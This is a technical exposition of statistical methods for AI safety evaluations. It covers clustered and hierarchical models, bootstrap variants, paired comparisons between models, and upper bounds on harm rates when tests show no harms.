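Trials usually belong to several groups at once, such as a prompt, a scenario, an author and a subject area. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites work by the econometrician Alberto Abadie and colleagues on how to choose the level for clustering errors in surveys and experiments. According to that work, the right level depends on how the units were sampled and how treatments were assigned, and cannot be chosen from correlation alone.

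The choice of cluster depends on what would change if the team built the evaluation set again. If the team would invent new scenarios and write 20 prompts for each, the scenario is the cluster. If five people wrote all the scenarios and the claim should also cover what other writers would produce, the writer is the cluster, and there are only five clusters. If the team deliberately chose six subject areas and makes claims only about those six, the areas are fixed and do not count as clusters.

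Prompts sampled at random from a pool don't need clustered standard errors, even if results correlate within topics. If an evaluator draws 480 requests at random from a log and only then labels them by topic, the ordinary standard error already includes the variation between topics.

When the levels are nested, clustering standard errors at the highest sampled level also accounts for correlation at the levels below it. For example, standard errors clustered by scenario account for correlation between repeated runs of the same prompt, because the formula includes every pair of runs within a scenario.

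Groups that cut across each other are harder to handle. In BioDisclose, DeepSeek's disclosure rate was 19.2% when the prompt assigned the model a role and 67.5% when it split the request into steps. Every scenario contains the same mix of four framings, so these differences average out within each scenario and barely affect the standard error clustered by scenario, which is about 2.9 points for DeepSeek. If the four framings were a random sample of possible framings, the standard error would be about 11 points. The framings were not chosen at random, and four is too few for a reliable figure, but the gap shows how much the choice of cluster can matter. Hierarchical models can include variation between scenarios and between framings at once.

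### The cluster bootstrap

The bootstrap also works with clusters if the evaluator resamples them whole:

1. List the clusters and keep each cluster's trials together.
2. Draw as many clusters as there were originally, at random and with replacement. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Include every trial from each drawn cluster. If a scenario appears twice, all its prompts count twice.
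4. Calculate the harm rate for this new data set.
5. Repeat the drawing thousands of times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting harm rates form the 95% interval.

Zhu and colleagues used 10,000 bootstrap repetitions. For a simple harm rate, the bootstrap gives an interval about as wide as the one from the clustered formula. It is more useful for statistics that have no convenient formula, such as the ratio of two harm rates or a score that combines several error rates.

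Resampling single responses breaks up the clusters and again treats correlated responses as independent. *Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026), a marketing study of whether AI models recommend individual estate agents, car dealers and insurance brokers, ran each of 120 prompts 20 times. For one set of results, resampling single responses gave intervals about a third narrower than resampling whole prompts.

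### Too few clusters

Both methods underestimate uncertainty when there are only a few clusters, no matter how many trials each one contains. One reason is that they measure deviations from the sample average, which lies closer to the sampled clusters than the true average does. With $G$ clusters of equal size, the estimated variance therefore averages only $(G-1)/G$ of its true value. This makes the standard error 2% too small with 24 clusters and 11% too small with five.

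A more serious problem is that the standard error is estimated from only $G$ numbers, so it will sometimes be much too small by chance, and the multiplier of 1.96 doesn't account for this. The problem is worse when harm is concentrated in a few clusters, because a sample that misses them has both a low harm rate and a low standard error. If 5% of scenarios account for all the harm, a sample of 24 scenarios will include none of them 29% of the time. The interval then has zero width, as the normal interval did for a hundred clean trials.

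Anglin measured the effect in a simulation of text classifiers that can be read as a safety evaluation with a 10% failure rate. The clusters were the people who wrote the texts, and $\rho$ was about 0.1. With around 30 texts per person, nominal 95% intervals from the cluster bootstrap contained the true rate less than 90% of the time when there were fewer than 20 people, and coverage was still below 95% with 50 people.

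The simplest of several common remedies is to multiply the variance by $G/(G-1)$ and replace 1.96 with the corresponding value from the $t$ distribution with $G-1$ degrees of freedom, which is 2.07 for 24 clusters and 2.78 for five. The $t$ distribution has heavier tails than the normal distribution to allow for the uncertainty in the standard error. More elaborate small-sample corrections also adjust for clusters of unequal size.

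Anglin applies the same idea by multiplying the effective sample size by $(1.96/t)^2$, which lowers it from 72 to 64 in the worked example. With a sample size of 64, the Wilson interval runs from 12.0% to 31.3%, compared with 16.7% to 23.8% when all 480 prompts are treated as independent. In Anglin's simulation with 20 people, an interval closely related to the Wilson interval had 93.0% coverage with the plain effective sample size and 94.7% with the adjusted one. A hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples people and then texts within each person, also reached 94.7% after Anglin added a pseudo-person with one success and one failure. The bootstrap was too cautious when each person had only about three texts.

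The wild cluster bootstrap is another option. To test whether the true harm rate could be, say, 10%, the evaluator calculates each cluster's excess over 10%, then repeatedly flips the signs of these excesses at random, a whole cluster at a time, and recalculates the test statistic. If the real statistic is more extreme than nearly all the flipped ones, 10% is implausible. The evaluator repeats the test for other rates, and those it does not reject form a confidence interval. Five clusters allow only 32 patterns of signs, too few for a two-sided test to reach the 5% level. The method also works best when excesses and shortfalls are about equally common, which is rarely true when most scenarios have no harm and a few have a lot.

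No fixed number of clusters is enough in every case. Didenko and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of about 50 from the econometricians Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller. They warn that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests with a nominal error rate of 5% give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. By the rule of thumb, 24 scenarios are too few for the uncorrected methods.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

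When two models answer the same prompts, the errors from clustering can partly cancel in the difference between their harm rates. A scenario that is unusually hard to refuse raises both rates and may leave the difference unchanged.

Suppose both models have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and the same $\rho$, and let $r$ be the correlation between their underlying harm rates across scenarios. If the models have nothing else in common, the difference between their harm rates has variance

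$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_A - \hat p_B) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho - m\rho r\bigr].$$

The term $m\rho r$ is the benefit of pairing. With 24 scenarios of 20 prompts, a $\rho$ of 0.3 and harm rates near 20%, treating all results as independent would give the difference a standard error of 2.6 points. The correct value depends on $r$:

| Correlation between the models across scenarios ($r$) | Standard error of the difference |
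|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 points |
| 0.5 | 5.0 points |
| 0.8 | 3.6 points |
| 1 | 2.2 points |

An evaluator who applies the single-model design effect of 6.7 here gets an error of 6.7 points whatever the value of $r$. This is too large whenever the two models struggle with the same scenarios. If $r$ is 1, the ordinary error is already too large, and the design effect makes it larger. Żatuchin gives this warning about the marketing study, where every model answered every prompt. The study had a $\rho$ of 0.258 within prompts and a design effect of 5.90, which is the right correction for comparing groups of prompts but not for comparing models.

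Miller recommends calculating the difference between the two models' scores on each prompt and applying the clustered formula to those differences, which avoids the need to estimate $r$. In BioDisclose, Gemini's disclosure rate was 27.3 points lower than Qwen's, and the interval for the difference, based on paired scenarios, was 17.4 points wide. Combining the two models' separate intervals as if they came from different scenarios would give a width of about 30 points. Treating all the results as independent would give about 12, so clustering reduced precision somewhat even with pairing.

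Pairing does not increase the number of clusters either. In one part of Żatuchin's study, nine English prompts had exact translations. Models named an individual in 36.7% of responses to the English prompts and 15.6% of responses to the translations. A test that treats the 360 responses as independent gives a $p$-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if language made no difference) of 0.0000073, while a test on the nine pairs gives 0.095. De Silva and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem when comparing their two best models. Paired tests gave a $p$-value of 0.15 with the question as the unit and 0.51 with the rule as the unit.

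Software may not account for clustering automatically. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that can resample whole clusters to get an interval for one model. The library's paired permutation test, however, flips the sign of each item's difference separately, which assumes that items are independent. If every scenario has the same number of items, an evaluator can avoid this problem by averaging the differences within each scenario and entering one row per scenario.

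### Clusters that nobody has labelled

These methods only work if the evaluator knows which trials belong together. Many safety datasets do not record who wrote a prompt, which older dataset it came from or which prompt it paraphrases, so an evaluator can cluster standard errors by every available label and still miss most of the dependence.

Even weak correlations matter if the hidden groups are large. Suppose 1,000 apparently independent prompts come from ten sources that supplied 100 each, with a $\rho$ of 0.02. The design effect is $1 + 99 \times 0.02 = 2.98$, and the effective sample size is 336. At an overall harm rate of 20%, the standard deviation of the sources' underlying rates would be less than six percentage points, so an evaluator could easily overlook the differences between sources.

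Near-paraphrases are the easiest correlated prompts to detect because their wording is similar. An evaluator can group prompts whose similarity exceeds a threshold and use the groups as clusters. The clusters depend on the threshold, as the count of duplicates in AdvBench did, so it makes sense to calculate the standard error at several thresholds and report how much it changes.

When in doubt, merging groups is safer than splitting them. Splitting related prompts omits the correlation between them from the variance estimate, while merging unrelated prompts keeps the estimate about right on average, though less stable. But if prompt A resembles B and B resembles C, a loose similarity threshold can chain most of the set into one cluster, which brings back the problem of having too few clusters.

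Text similarity also misses prompts that look different but exploit the same weakness, and whole scenarios can overlap in the same way. Suppose the 24 scenarios in the worked example are 12 ideas, each written up in two settings, and that a model treats both versions alike. The true clusters then contain 40 prompts each, the effective sample size is 38 instead of 72, and the true standard error is 6.5 points, but clustering by the 24 scenario labels would still give about 4.7. Reading the scenarios side by side is probably the best way to notice this, and it is practical for 24 scenarios but not for 480 prompts.

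## Hierarchical models for repeated runs and nested tasks

When an evaluator runs each prompt several times, the clusters are easy to identify because every run has a known prompt. It is harder to decide how many runs to do and how to combine them. Clustered standard errors give only the uncertainty in the overall harm rate. A hierarchical model, which has separate variation at each level, such as scenario, prompt and run, also estimates how much each level contributes and how risky each scenario is. However, it needs more assumptions, some of which are hard to check.

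### Why further runs soon stop helping

As shown earlier, extra runs of a prompt reduce only the part of the variance that comes from differences between runs. If $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation between two runs of one prompt, the variance with $K$ runs on each of $n$ independent prompts is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right].$$

Miller considers a case where the prompts' rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes $\rho$ one third. Compared with a single run per prompt, two runs cut the variance by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths. Even unlimited runs would cut it by only two thirds.

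If writing a prompt costs $w$ times as much as running it once, the most precise design for a fixed budget has $K = \sqrt{w(1-\rho)/\rho}$ runs per prompt. With $w = 10$ and $\rho = 1/3$, the best number is four or five. With the same $w$ but $\rho = 0.8$, because most prompts give nearly the same result every time, the best number is one or two.

Pooling all the runs as if they were independent hides the uncertainty that comes from testing only a few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 tasks with evenly spread success rates and 20 runs each. The average success rate was 48.3%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points for the wider population of tasks and 2.0 points for these 20 tasks alone. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, which was too small for the wider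 population and too large for the 20 tasks. With 100 runs per task, the pooled error would fall to about 1.1 points, even though the evaluation would still cover only 20 tasks.

Some evaluators try to remove the variation between runs by lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Miller advises against this. Suppose a model's chances of answering each question on a true-or-false test correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A temperature of zero rounds each chance to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. This equals the total variance of a single run at the normal temperature, but repeated runs can no longer reduce it. Rounding can also hide harm in a safety test, because a prompt that draws a harmful answer 5% of the time may never draw one at temperature zero.

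### The beta-binomial model

The simplest hierarchical model for counts gives each cluster its own harm rate. In the beta-binomial model, cluster $c$ has a rate $\theta_c$ from a beta distribution, and the number of harmful outcomes $Y_c$ in its $m$ trials follows a binomial distribution with that rate:

$$\theta_c \sim \mathrm{Beta}(a,b), \qquad Y_c \mid \theta_c \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(m,\theta_c).$$

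The beta distribution covers values between 0 and 1. Its mean is $\mu = a/(a+b)$ and its variance is $\mu(1-\mu)/(a+b+1)$. A single trial has total variance $\mu(1-\mu)$, so the share that lies between clusters is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{a+b+1}.$$

The earlier example of 24 scenarios had a harm rate of 20% and a $\rho$ of 0.3, which correspond to $a \approx 0.47$ and $b \approx 1.87$. With these values, about a third of scenarios have a harm rate below 5%, and about one in eight has a rate above 50%. The design effect does not give these shares. They depend on the assumed beta shape, and another distribution with the same mean and $\rho$ would give different ones.

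Agent evaluations often show why each task needs its own rate. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, examined 11,650 results from four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten repeats per task and model at each setting. On most tasks, agents succeeded either every time or never. A binomial model with a single rate for a group of tasks cannot reproduce that pattern, but a beta distribution with $a$ and $b$ below 1 can, because it puts most of its weight near 0 and 1.

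### Partial pooling

A scenario with three prompts and no harmful outcomes is probably not perfectly safe. An evaluator could take its observed rate of 0% at face value, or ignore the scenario's own results and give it the overall average. Partial pooling is a compromise that depends on how much data the scenario has and how much scenarios differ. If $a$ and $b$ are known, a scenario with $k$ harms in $m$ trials has the estimated rate

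$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+m}.$$

The table applies this to four scenarios from an evaluation with an overall harm rate of 20%.

| Harmful outcomes | Observed rate | Estimate if ρ = 0.3 | Estimate if ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 8.8% | 17.3% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 65.0% | 30.9% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 2.1% | 9.7% |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 55.8% | 40.5% |

Estimates for small scenarios move further towards 20% than estimates for large ones, and all estimates move further when scenarios are alike. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) illustrates the benefit with a benchmark in which one task has few questions. With the bootstrap, that task's instability carries over to the overall score, while a beta-binomial model with prior information reduces it.

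In safety work, partial pooling also makes the worst scenario look better. Twelve harmful answers out of 20 are a serious finding whatever the other scenarios show, and a pooled estimate of 40.5% could mislead a reader who doesn't see the raw count. Pooled estimates are more accurate on average over many scenarios, but that average includes the harmless ones. Evaluators should therefore publish the raw counts alongside any pooled estimates.

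### Mixed models for several levels

The beta-binomial model has one level of clusters, while an agent evaluation may have families of tasks, several tasks in each family and several runs of each task. A logistic mixed model can include all of them. It works with the log odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, which can take any value, and adds one term per level. For family $i$, prompt or task $j$ and run $r$,

$$\log\frac{p_{ijr}}{1-p_{ijr}} = \beta + f_i + u_{ij} + w_r.$$

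The model treats $f_i$, $u_{ij}$ and $w_r$ as random effects, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance estimated from the data. The run term $w_r$ is useful if one run covers the whole test set, for example a nightly pass on the same software version, because all results from one night can shift together. If every attempt starts independently, the randomness in each outcome already covers the variation between runs, and the evaluator can drop $w_r$.

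Random effects can also cross, so a model for BioDisclose can have one term for the scenario and another for the framing.

The constant $\beta$ gives the harm rate of a typical prompt, with all random effects at zero, and this can be far below the average rate. Suppose the typical prompt has a harm rate of 2% and the random effects together have a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale. The harm rate averaged over all prompts is then 7.3%, more than three times what an evaluator would get by converting $\beta$ directly into a percentage. The riskiest 7% of prompts account for nearly half of that average.

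### How the models perform in tests

Bowyer and colleagues repeated their coverage simulations with clustered questions, using the same four data set sizes from 3 to 100. For each of 100 true rates, they generated 200 data sets at each size, with cluster rates that followed a beta distribution. In small samples, both the ordinary normal interval and the clustered one contained the true rate too rarely. Only the Bayesian interval from a beta-binomial model had coverage close to the right level at all four sizes.

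The result is favourable partly because the simulated clusters followed the distribution that the Bayesian model assumed. The method still performed well when Bowyer and colleagues varied the true overall rate, but they always drew the strength of clustering from the model's own prior. The most extreme fixed rate they tested was 0.95, which corresponds to a harm rate of 5%, so the tests provide less evidence about rarer harms.

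Luettgau and colleagues applied their hierarchical model to real results, so there is no known true rate to check its estimates against. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The simple average over all questions is about 78%, while the hierarchical model put overall performance at about 66%, halfway between the two domains. They describe the simple average as an overestimate, but the difference comes mainly from giving the two domains equal weight, which is a decision about the target population. Averaging the two percentages gives the same 66%.

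In a second example, they compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. Standard *t*-tests and the hierarchical model both found clear differences on the same two benchmarks. Each benchmark had between 257 and 3,498 questions, probably enough that the hierarchical model could improve little on the *t*-tests.

However, their rule for declaring two models equivalent is unsafe. Two models count as equivalent when the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose one model produces no harm in three runs and another produces 40 harmful outcomes in 200. With a uniform prior, the first interval runs from 0% to 53% and contains the second, which runs from about 15% to 26%. An evaluator following the rule would conclude that the models are equally safe, despite having too little data on the first to tell.

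Keller and colleagues tested mixed models in simulation and on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The mixed model's estimates of average performance on a wider population of questions were similar to those from simpler methods. On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave the narrowest intervals, followed by intervals based on each question's average over repeated runs. The ordinary formula gave the widest. In its summary, NIST claims greater precision only for mixed models that are "well specified", meaning their assumptions fit the data.

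The separate variance estimates were also useful for planning. Models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and one about spotting invalid arguments. Scores on the table questions varied less between runs but more between questions, a difference the average doesn't show. For a claim about similar questions in general, an evaluator should spend additional money on new table questions, while repeated runs would help more with the arguments.

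*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), compared naive intervals, a bootstrap over single items, a cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models on question-answering benchmarks and one agent benchmark. On the agent benchmark, it estimated how much additional reasoning effort improves performance and repeated the analysis with different amounts of data. The hierarchical model's estimates were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

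Stable estimates are desirable when each run is expensive, but they are not necessarily accurate. A prior that pulls every estimate towards the same value makes results more stable whether or not that value is right. Simulations with a known effect of reasoning effort would be stronger evidence of accuracy. For now, Bowyer and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on coverage, but it applies to conditions that suit their model.

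### Resampling every level

A hierarchical bootstrap accounts for several levels of grouping without assuming a distribution for any of them. METR used one to estimate uncertainty in the time horizons it published in 2025. A time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI agent completes 50% of the time. METR resampled task families, then tasks within each chosen family, then attempts at each chosen task, and recalculated the horizon each time. The method suits time horizons because they come from a fitted curve and have no simple standard error. It does not account for uncertainty about the shape of the curve or the human times.

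The top level of resampling determines what the interval covers. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for agents that operate ordinary software. Within each application, the procedure resamples scenarios, then configurations of the environment, then runs. Because the applications stay fixed, the interval accounts for uncertainty about new scenarios in those applications but not about other software. METR's procedure instead treats its task families as a sample from a larger set.

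Resampling at every level also counts some uncertainty twice. The observed average for a task already includes random variation from its particular runs, so resampling whole tasks captures that variation, and resampling the runs adds part of it again. With three trials per cluster and a $\rho$ of 0.1, the estimated variance is about 50% too large and the standard error about 22% too large. This probably explains why Anglin found the hierarchical bootstrap too conservative when each person had written only about three texts. With 30 texts per person, the standard error is only about 11% too large, which helps offset the underestimate from having few people.

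### Wrong shapes, dominant priors and missing levels

A mixed model can have the right mean and variance for the log odds and still give the wrong average harm rate. In the example with a typical rate of 2%, a normal distribution on the log-odds scale implied an average of 7.3%. If prompts instead fall into two groups, with a harm rate of 53% for a fifth of them and 0.7% for the rest, the log odds have the same mean and standard deviation, but the true average is 11.1%. Two groups like these are plausible if the AI model has one specific weakness and otherwise refuses reliably.

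The simple average of the observed results does not depend on the shape of this distribution. If every prompt has the same number of runs and the fitted model's average differs noticeably from the simple average, the evaluator should suspect the fitted model. The evaluator can also simulate new data from the fitted model and check whether as many scenarios have zero or very high harm as in the real data.

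With few clusters, the prior can determine much of the answer. Bowyer and colleagues use a prior for the strength of clustering that has a median $\rho$ of 0.59 and gives a probability of about one in 8,000 that $\rho$ is below 0.1. The five values estimated for BioDisclose, from 0.03 to 0.36, all lie in the lowest 17% of this prior. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues use a much tighter prior for differences between domains. At a harm rate of 20%, it puts 95% of its weight on values of $\rho$ below about 0.006.

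The two priors are for different kinds of cluster, and using either one for a handful of scenarios would impose a strong assumption about how much the scenarios vary. The first would tend to make the interval too wide and the second too narrow. In the coding and reasoning example, the two observed domain scores have a standard deviation of about 1.26 on the log-odds scale. Combining them with the tight prior gives, by a rough calculation, an estimated standard deviation near 0.35, so a prediction for a third domain would be far too confident. Having thousands of questions does not help, because there are still only two domains. Repeating the analysis with a much wider and a much narrower prior shows how much the result depends on the choice of prior.

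Leaving out a level does the most damage at the top of the hierarchy. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) writes out the variance for three nested levels. For $F$ families with $T$ tasks each and $K$ runs of each task, it is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{family}}}{F} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{FT} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{FTK}.$$

Pooling all the runs divides the family variance by $FTK$ as well, which understates its contribution by a factor of $TK$. Suppose the harm rate is 20%, and that 10% of the variance lies between families, 20% between tasks in a family and 70% between runs. With 8 families of 5 tasks and 10 runs per task, the correct standard error is 5.5 percentage points. A model with terms for tasks but not families would give 3.8 points, and pooling would give 2.0.

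The same formula shows where additional effort would reduce the error.

| Families | Tasks per family | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 10 | 400 | 5.5 points |
| 8 | 5 | 100 | 4,000 | 5.3 points |
| 8 | 10 | 5 | 400 | 5.2 points |
| 16 | 5 | 5 | 400 | 4.1 points |

Running the same tasks ten times as often improves precision less than doubling the number of tasks and halving the runs per task. Task families account for only a tenth of the variance, but the number of families affects precision most because there are so few of them.

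### When clustered standard errors are enough

Many evaluations need only an overall harm rate with a valid interval. For these, an evaluator can average the runs of each prompt and calculate the standard error from those averages, as Miller recommends, or cluster at a higher level if prompts share a scenario. This requires no prior or assumption about the shape of the distribution, and another researcher can check it with a spreadsheet. If there are several dozen clusters of similar size, and harm occurs in many of them, a hierarchical model should give nearly the same interval.

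Mixed models can also be hard to fit to small evaluation samples, as Arawjo (2026) notes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. Arawjo also cites a warning by Keller and colleagues that very small benchmarks limit any frequentist method, meaning one that uses no prior. Bayesian methods are not automatically safe either, since Arawjo reports that an existing one for comparing two models on paired yes-or-no results deteriorates beyond about 125 items.

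A hierarchical model is worth the additional work when the evaluator needs a harm rate for each scenario, has very uneven amounts of data, or is deciding how to divide the next budget between prompts and runs. It can also help when there are only 10 or 20 clusters, where uncorrected clustered standard errors are too small, provided the conclusion holds under a different prior.

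## What zero observed harms shows when tests are correlated

A well-trained model often produces no harmful outcomes in a safety evaluation. The ordinary and clustered standard errors are then both zero, and the data can't be used to estimate $\rho$. Observing no harms still limits how high the harm rate can plausibly be, but that limit depends on how the trials are correlated, which the evaluator has to learn from other evidence.

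### The rule of three

If $n$ trials are independent and share a harm rate $p$, the chance that all of them are clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\,\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the bound is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 520 independent prompts, the number in AdvBench, the exact bound is 0.57%.

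The bound is one-sided, so the whole 5% error allowance applies to the upper limit. For 100 trials with no observed harms, the bound is 3.0%, compared with an upper limit of 3.6% for the two-sided exact interval.

### Common harms and rare harms

Observing zero harms is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would probably have produced the same result. In a preprint from the research lab of APIsec, a security company, Kaur calculates that a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% has a 59.4% chance of answering 520 independent prompts without a harmful answer. At a harm rate of 1%, the chance falls to 0.5%.

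To turn this into a measure of evidence, Kaur compares an elevated harm rate $p_u$ with an acceptable rate $p_s$, usually half as high. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

Multiplying the prior odds of the elevated rate by $\Lambda_0$ gives the odds after the test. Solving for $n$ gives the number of prompts needed to reduce those odds by a chosen factor. The results below assume $p_s = p_u/2$.

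| Elevated harm rate | Chance of a clean result in 520 prompts | Reduction in the odds from that result | Clean prompts needed to reduce the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 13.7-fold | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 1.3-fold | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 1.03-fold | 46,049 |

The reduction needed depends on the stakes. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two rates start out equally likely, Kaur's rule requires a hundredfold reduction. That takes 915 clean prompts if the elevated rate is 1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

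The evidence is weak at low harm rates partly because each rate is being compared with half that rate. But even compared with a model that never causes harm, 520 clean prompts reduce the odds of a 0.1% harm rate by a factor of only 1.7, since $1/0.594 \approx 1.7$.

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single observed harm and concludes that above a harm rate of about 0.13%, the clean result is the stronger evidence for a test of this size. This is true of the size of the two likelihood ratios, but the two results don't always favour opposite rates. Above about 0.27%, one harm in 520 prompts also favours the lower rate, because more harms would be expected at the higher rate. At 1%, one harm favours the lower rate by a factor of almost seven. So a clean result outweighs a single harm that favours the higher rate only between 0.13% and 0.27%.

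Bounding one model's harm rate also takes far fewer prompts than showing that a new model is safer than an old one. If a model's harm rate is 1%, a test of 299 prompts has less than a 5% chance of finding no harms, and seven of the eight test suites that Kaur examined are at least that large. Detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts for each model.

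### Prompts in families

All these numbers assume independent prompts. AdvBench, however, contains many near-copies. Suppose instead that 520 prompts form 52 families of ten, with a $\rho$ of 0.1 within families and a harm rate of 1%. In the beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own harm rate, this means $a = 0.09$ and $b = 8.91$. The chance that a family of ten is clean is

$$\prod_{j=0}^{9}\frac{b+j}{a+b+j} = 93.2\%,$$

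compared with $0.99^{10} = 90.4\%$ for independent prompts. The expected number of harms is the same in both cases, but correlated harms bunch together in fewer families and leave more families clean. Over 52 families, the chance of a clean result rises from 0.5% to 2.6%, and the 95% upper bound rises from 0.57% to 0.82%.

The clean result also becomes weaker evidence in Kaur's sense, reducing the odds of a 1% harm rate against a 0.5% rate by a factor of 6.2 instead of 13.7. Even this modest amount of clustering would therefore invalidate Kaur's conclusion that AdvBench can support a tenfold update at this harm rate.

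A common shortcut, dividing the number of prompts by the design effect and applying the ordinary formula, gives results that are too pessimistic here. The design effect is 1.9 and the effective sample size is 274, so the shortcut gives a 6.4% chance of a clean result and an upper bound of 1.09%.

This is because the design effect describes variance, while the chance of seeing no harm depends on how many families contain any. When harm is rare, the average affected family in this model has about 1.4 harmful outcomes, so the 520 prompts count as $520/1.43 \approx 363$ independent ones. The design effect of 1.9 is roughly the average number of harmful outcomes in the family of a randomly chosen harmful outcome. This average is higher because it counts badly affected families more often, just as the average student sits in a class larger than the average class size.

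Plant pathologists have the same problem when they use the share of diseased leaves to predict how many plants have at least one. *An effective sample size for predicting plant disease incidence* (1999) replaces the number of leaves per plant with a smaller number, chosen so that the binomial model gives the same chance of a healthy plant as the beta-binomial model. This number generally lies between the usual effective sample size and the actual count, as 363 does here.

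The shortcut errs on the side of caution when families are equal in size and most of them would contain no harm, but it can err in the other direction when there are a few large families. Suppose an evaluation has five families of 100 prompts, and each family is equally likely to have a harm rate of 10% or zero. The probability of observing no harms is then 3.1%, but the shortcut gives 1.6%.

### Choosing a value for ρ

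The bound of 0.82% holds only if $\rho$ is 0.1 and the families' harm rates follow a beta distribution. The next table varies $\rho$ but keeps the 52 families and the beta distribution.

| $\rho$ | Chance of a clean result at $p = 1\%$ | 95% upper bound | Upper bound from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 0.82% | 1.09% |
| 0.3 | 10.5% | 1.33% | 2.11% |
| 1 | 59.3% | 5.6% | 5.6% |

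The last row needs no assumption about correlation within families. If the 52 families are independent and none shows harm, then with 95% confidence at most 5.6% of families contain any harm, and the harm rate per prompt cannot exceed that share. An evaluator who knows nothing about $\rho$ can therefore claim an upper bound of 5.6%, but not 0.57%.

In this example, the shape of the distribution of harm rates across families matters less than $\rho$. With $\rho$ fixed at 0.1, the upper bound could range from 0.63% to 0.89%. It is lowest if a very few families always produce harm and the rest share a low rate. It is highest if about a tenth of families share a harm rate near 11% and the others have none, as when a model has a single specific weakness.

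The correction is larger for the BioDisclose design, which has 24 scenarios with 20 prompts each. If all 480 prompts were independent, a clean result would give a bound of 0.62%. With a $\rho$ of 0.3, the beta-binomial bound is 2.2% and the shortcut gives 4.1%. The shape also matters more with families this large, since the least favourable shape gives a bound of 3.8%.

An evaluator can estimate $\rho$ from an earlier model that failed some of the prompts, or from a broader scoring rule that also counts partly harmful answers. Both are imperfect substitutes because $\rho$ varied so much between systems in BioDisclose. Kaur recommends publishing the exact interval for the actual number of prompts alongside a beta-binomial interval, and advises against applying the exact method to an effective sample size, which is usually not a whole number. When no harms are observed, publishing the beta-binomial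 bound for several values of $\rho$ would help.

### When every test might pass for the same reason

Dependence within families of prompts is relatively mild, because different families still provide separate evidence. A fault in the evaluation itself, however, can affect every trial. If the judge never detects a certain kind of harm, or the test environment lacks a tool that the model would need to cause it, a thousand clean results provide no more evidence about that harm than one does.

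Engineers who certify safety software have studied this problem. A nuclear reactor's protection system may have to pass tens of thousands of simulated emergencies without a failure. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) calculated how confident an assessor can be in the software after such a run if they doubt that the tests are independent.

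Their model has two parameters. One is the failure rate $x$, and the other is the probability $\lambda$ that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of $n$ clean tests in a row is

$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

If $\lambda = x$, the tests are independent and the expression reduces to $(1-x)^n$. If $\lambda$ is higher than $x$, failures come in bursts. At $\lambda = 0.5$, bursts average two failures, so a long clean run gives about as much evidence as half as many independent tests. At $\lambda = 1$, all tests have the same result, and the chance of a clean run is $1-x$ however long it is.

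An assessor seldom knows enough to specify a full prior distribution over both parameters. Salako and Zhao ask for only four pieces of prior knowledge:

1. a continuous prior distribution for the failure rate;
2. a probability $\phi_1$ that successive tests are negatively correlated;
3. a probability $\phi_2$ that they are positively correlated;
4. moderate prior confidence that the failure rate is below the target $b$, between $\phi_1$ and $1-\phi_2$.

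Many joint priors satisfy these conditions. The theorem gives the one that yields the lowest confidence in the target after $n$ clean tests. Using this worst-case prior is called conservative Bayesian inference. The prior puts all of $\phi_2$ on systems that miss the target but whose tests all have the same result, so a clean run is almost certain despite the high failure rate. When $\phi_1 = \phi_2 = 0$, the theorem gives the ordinary Bayesian answer.

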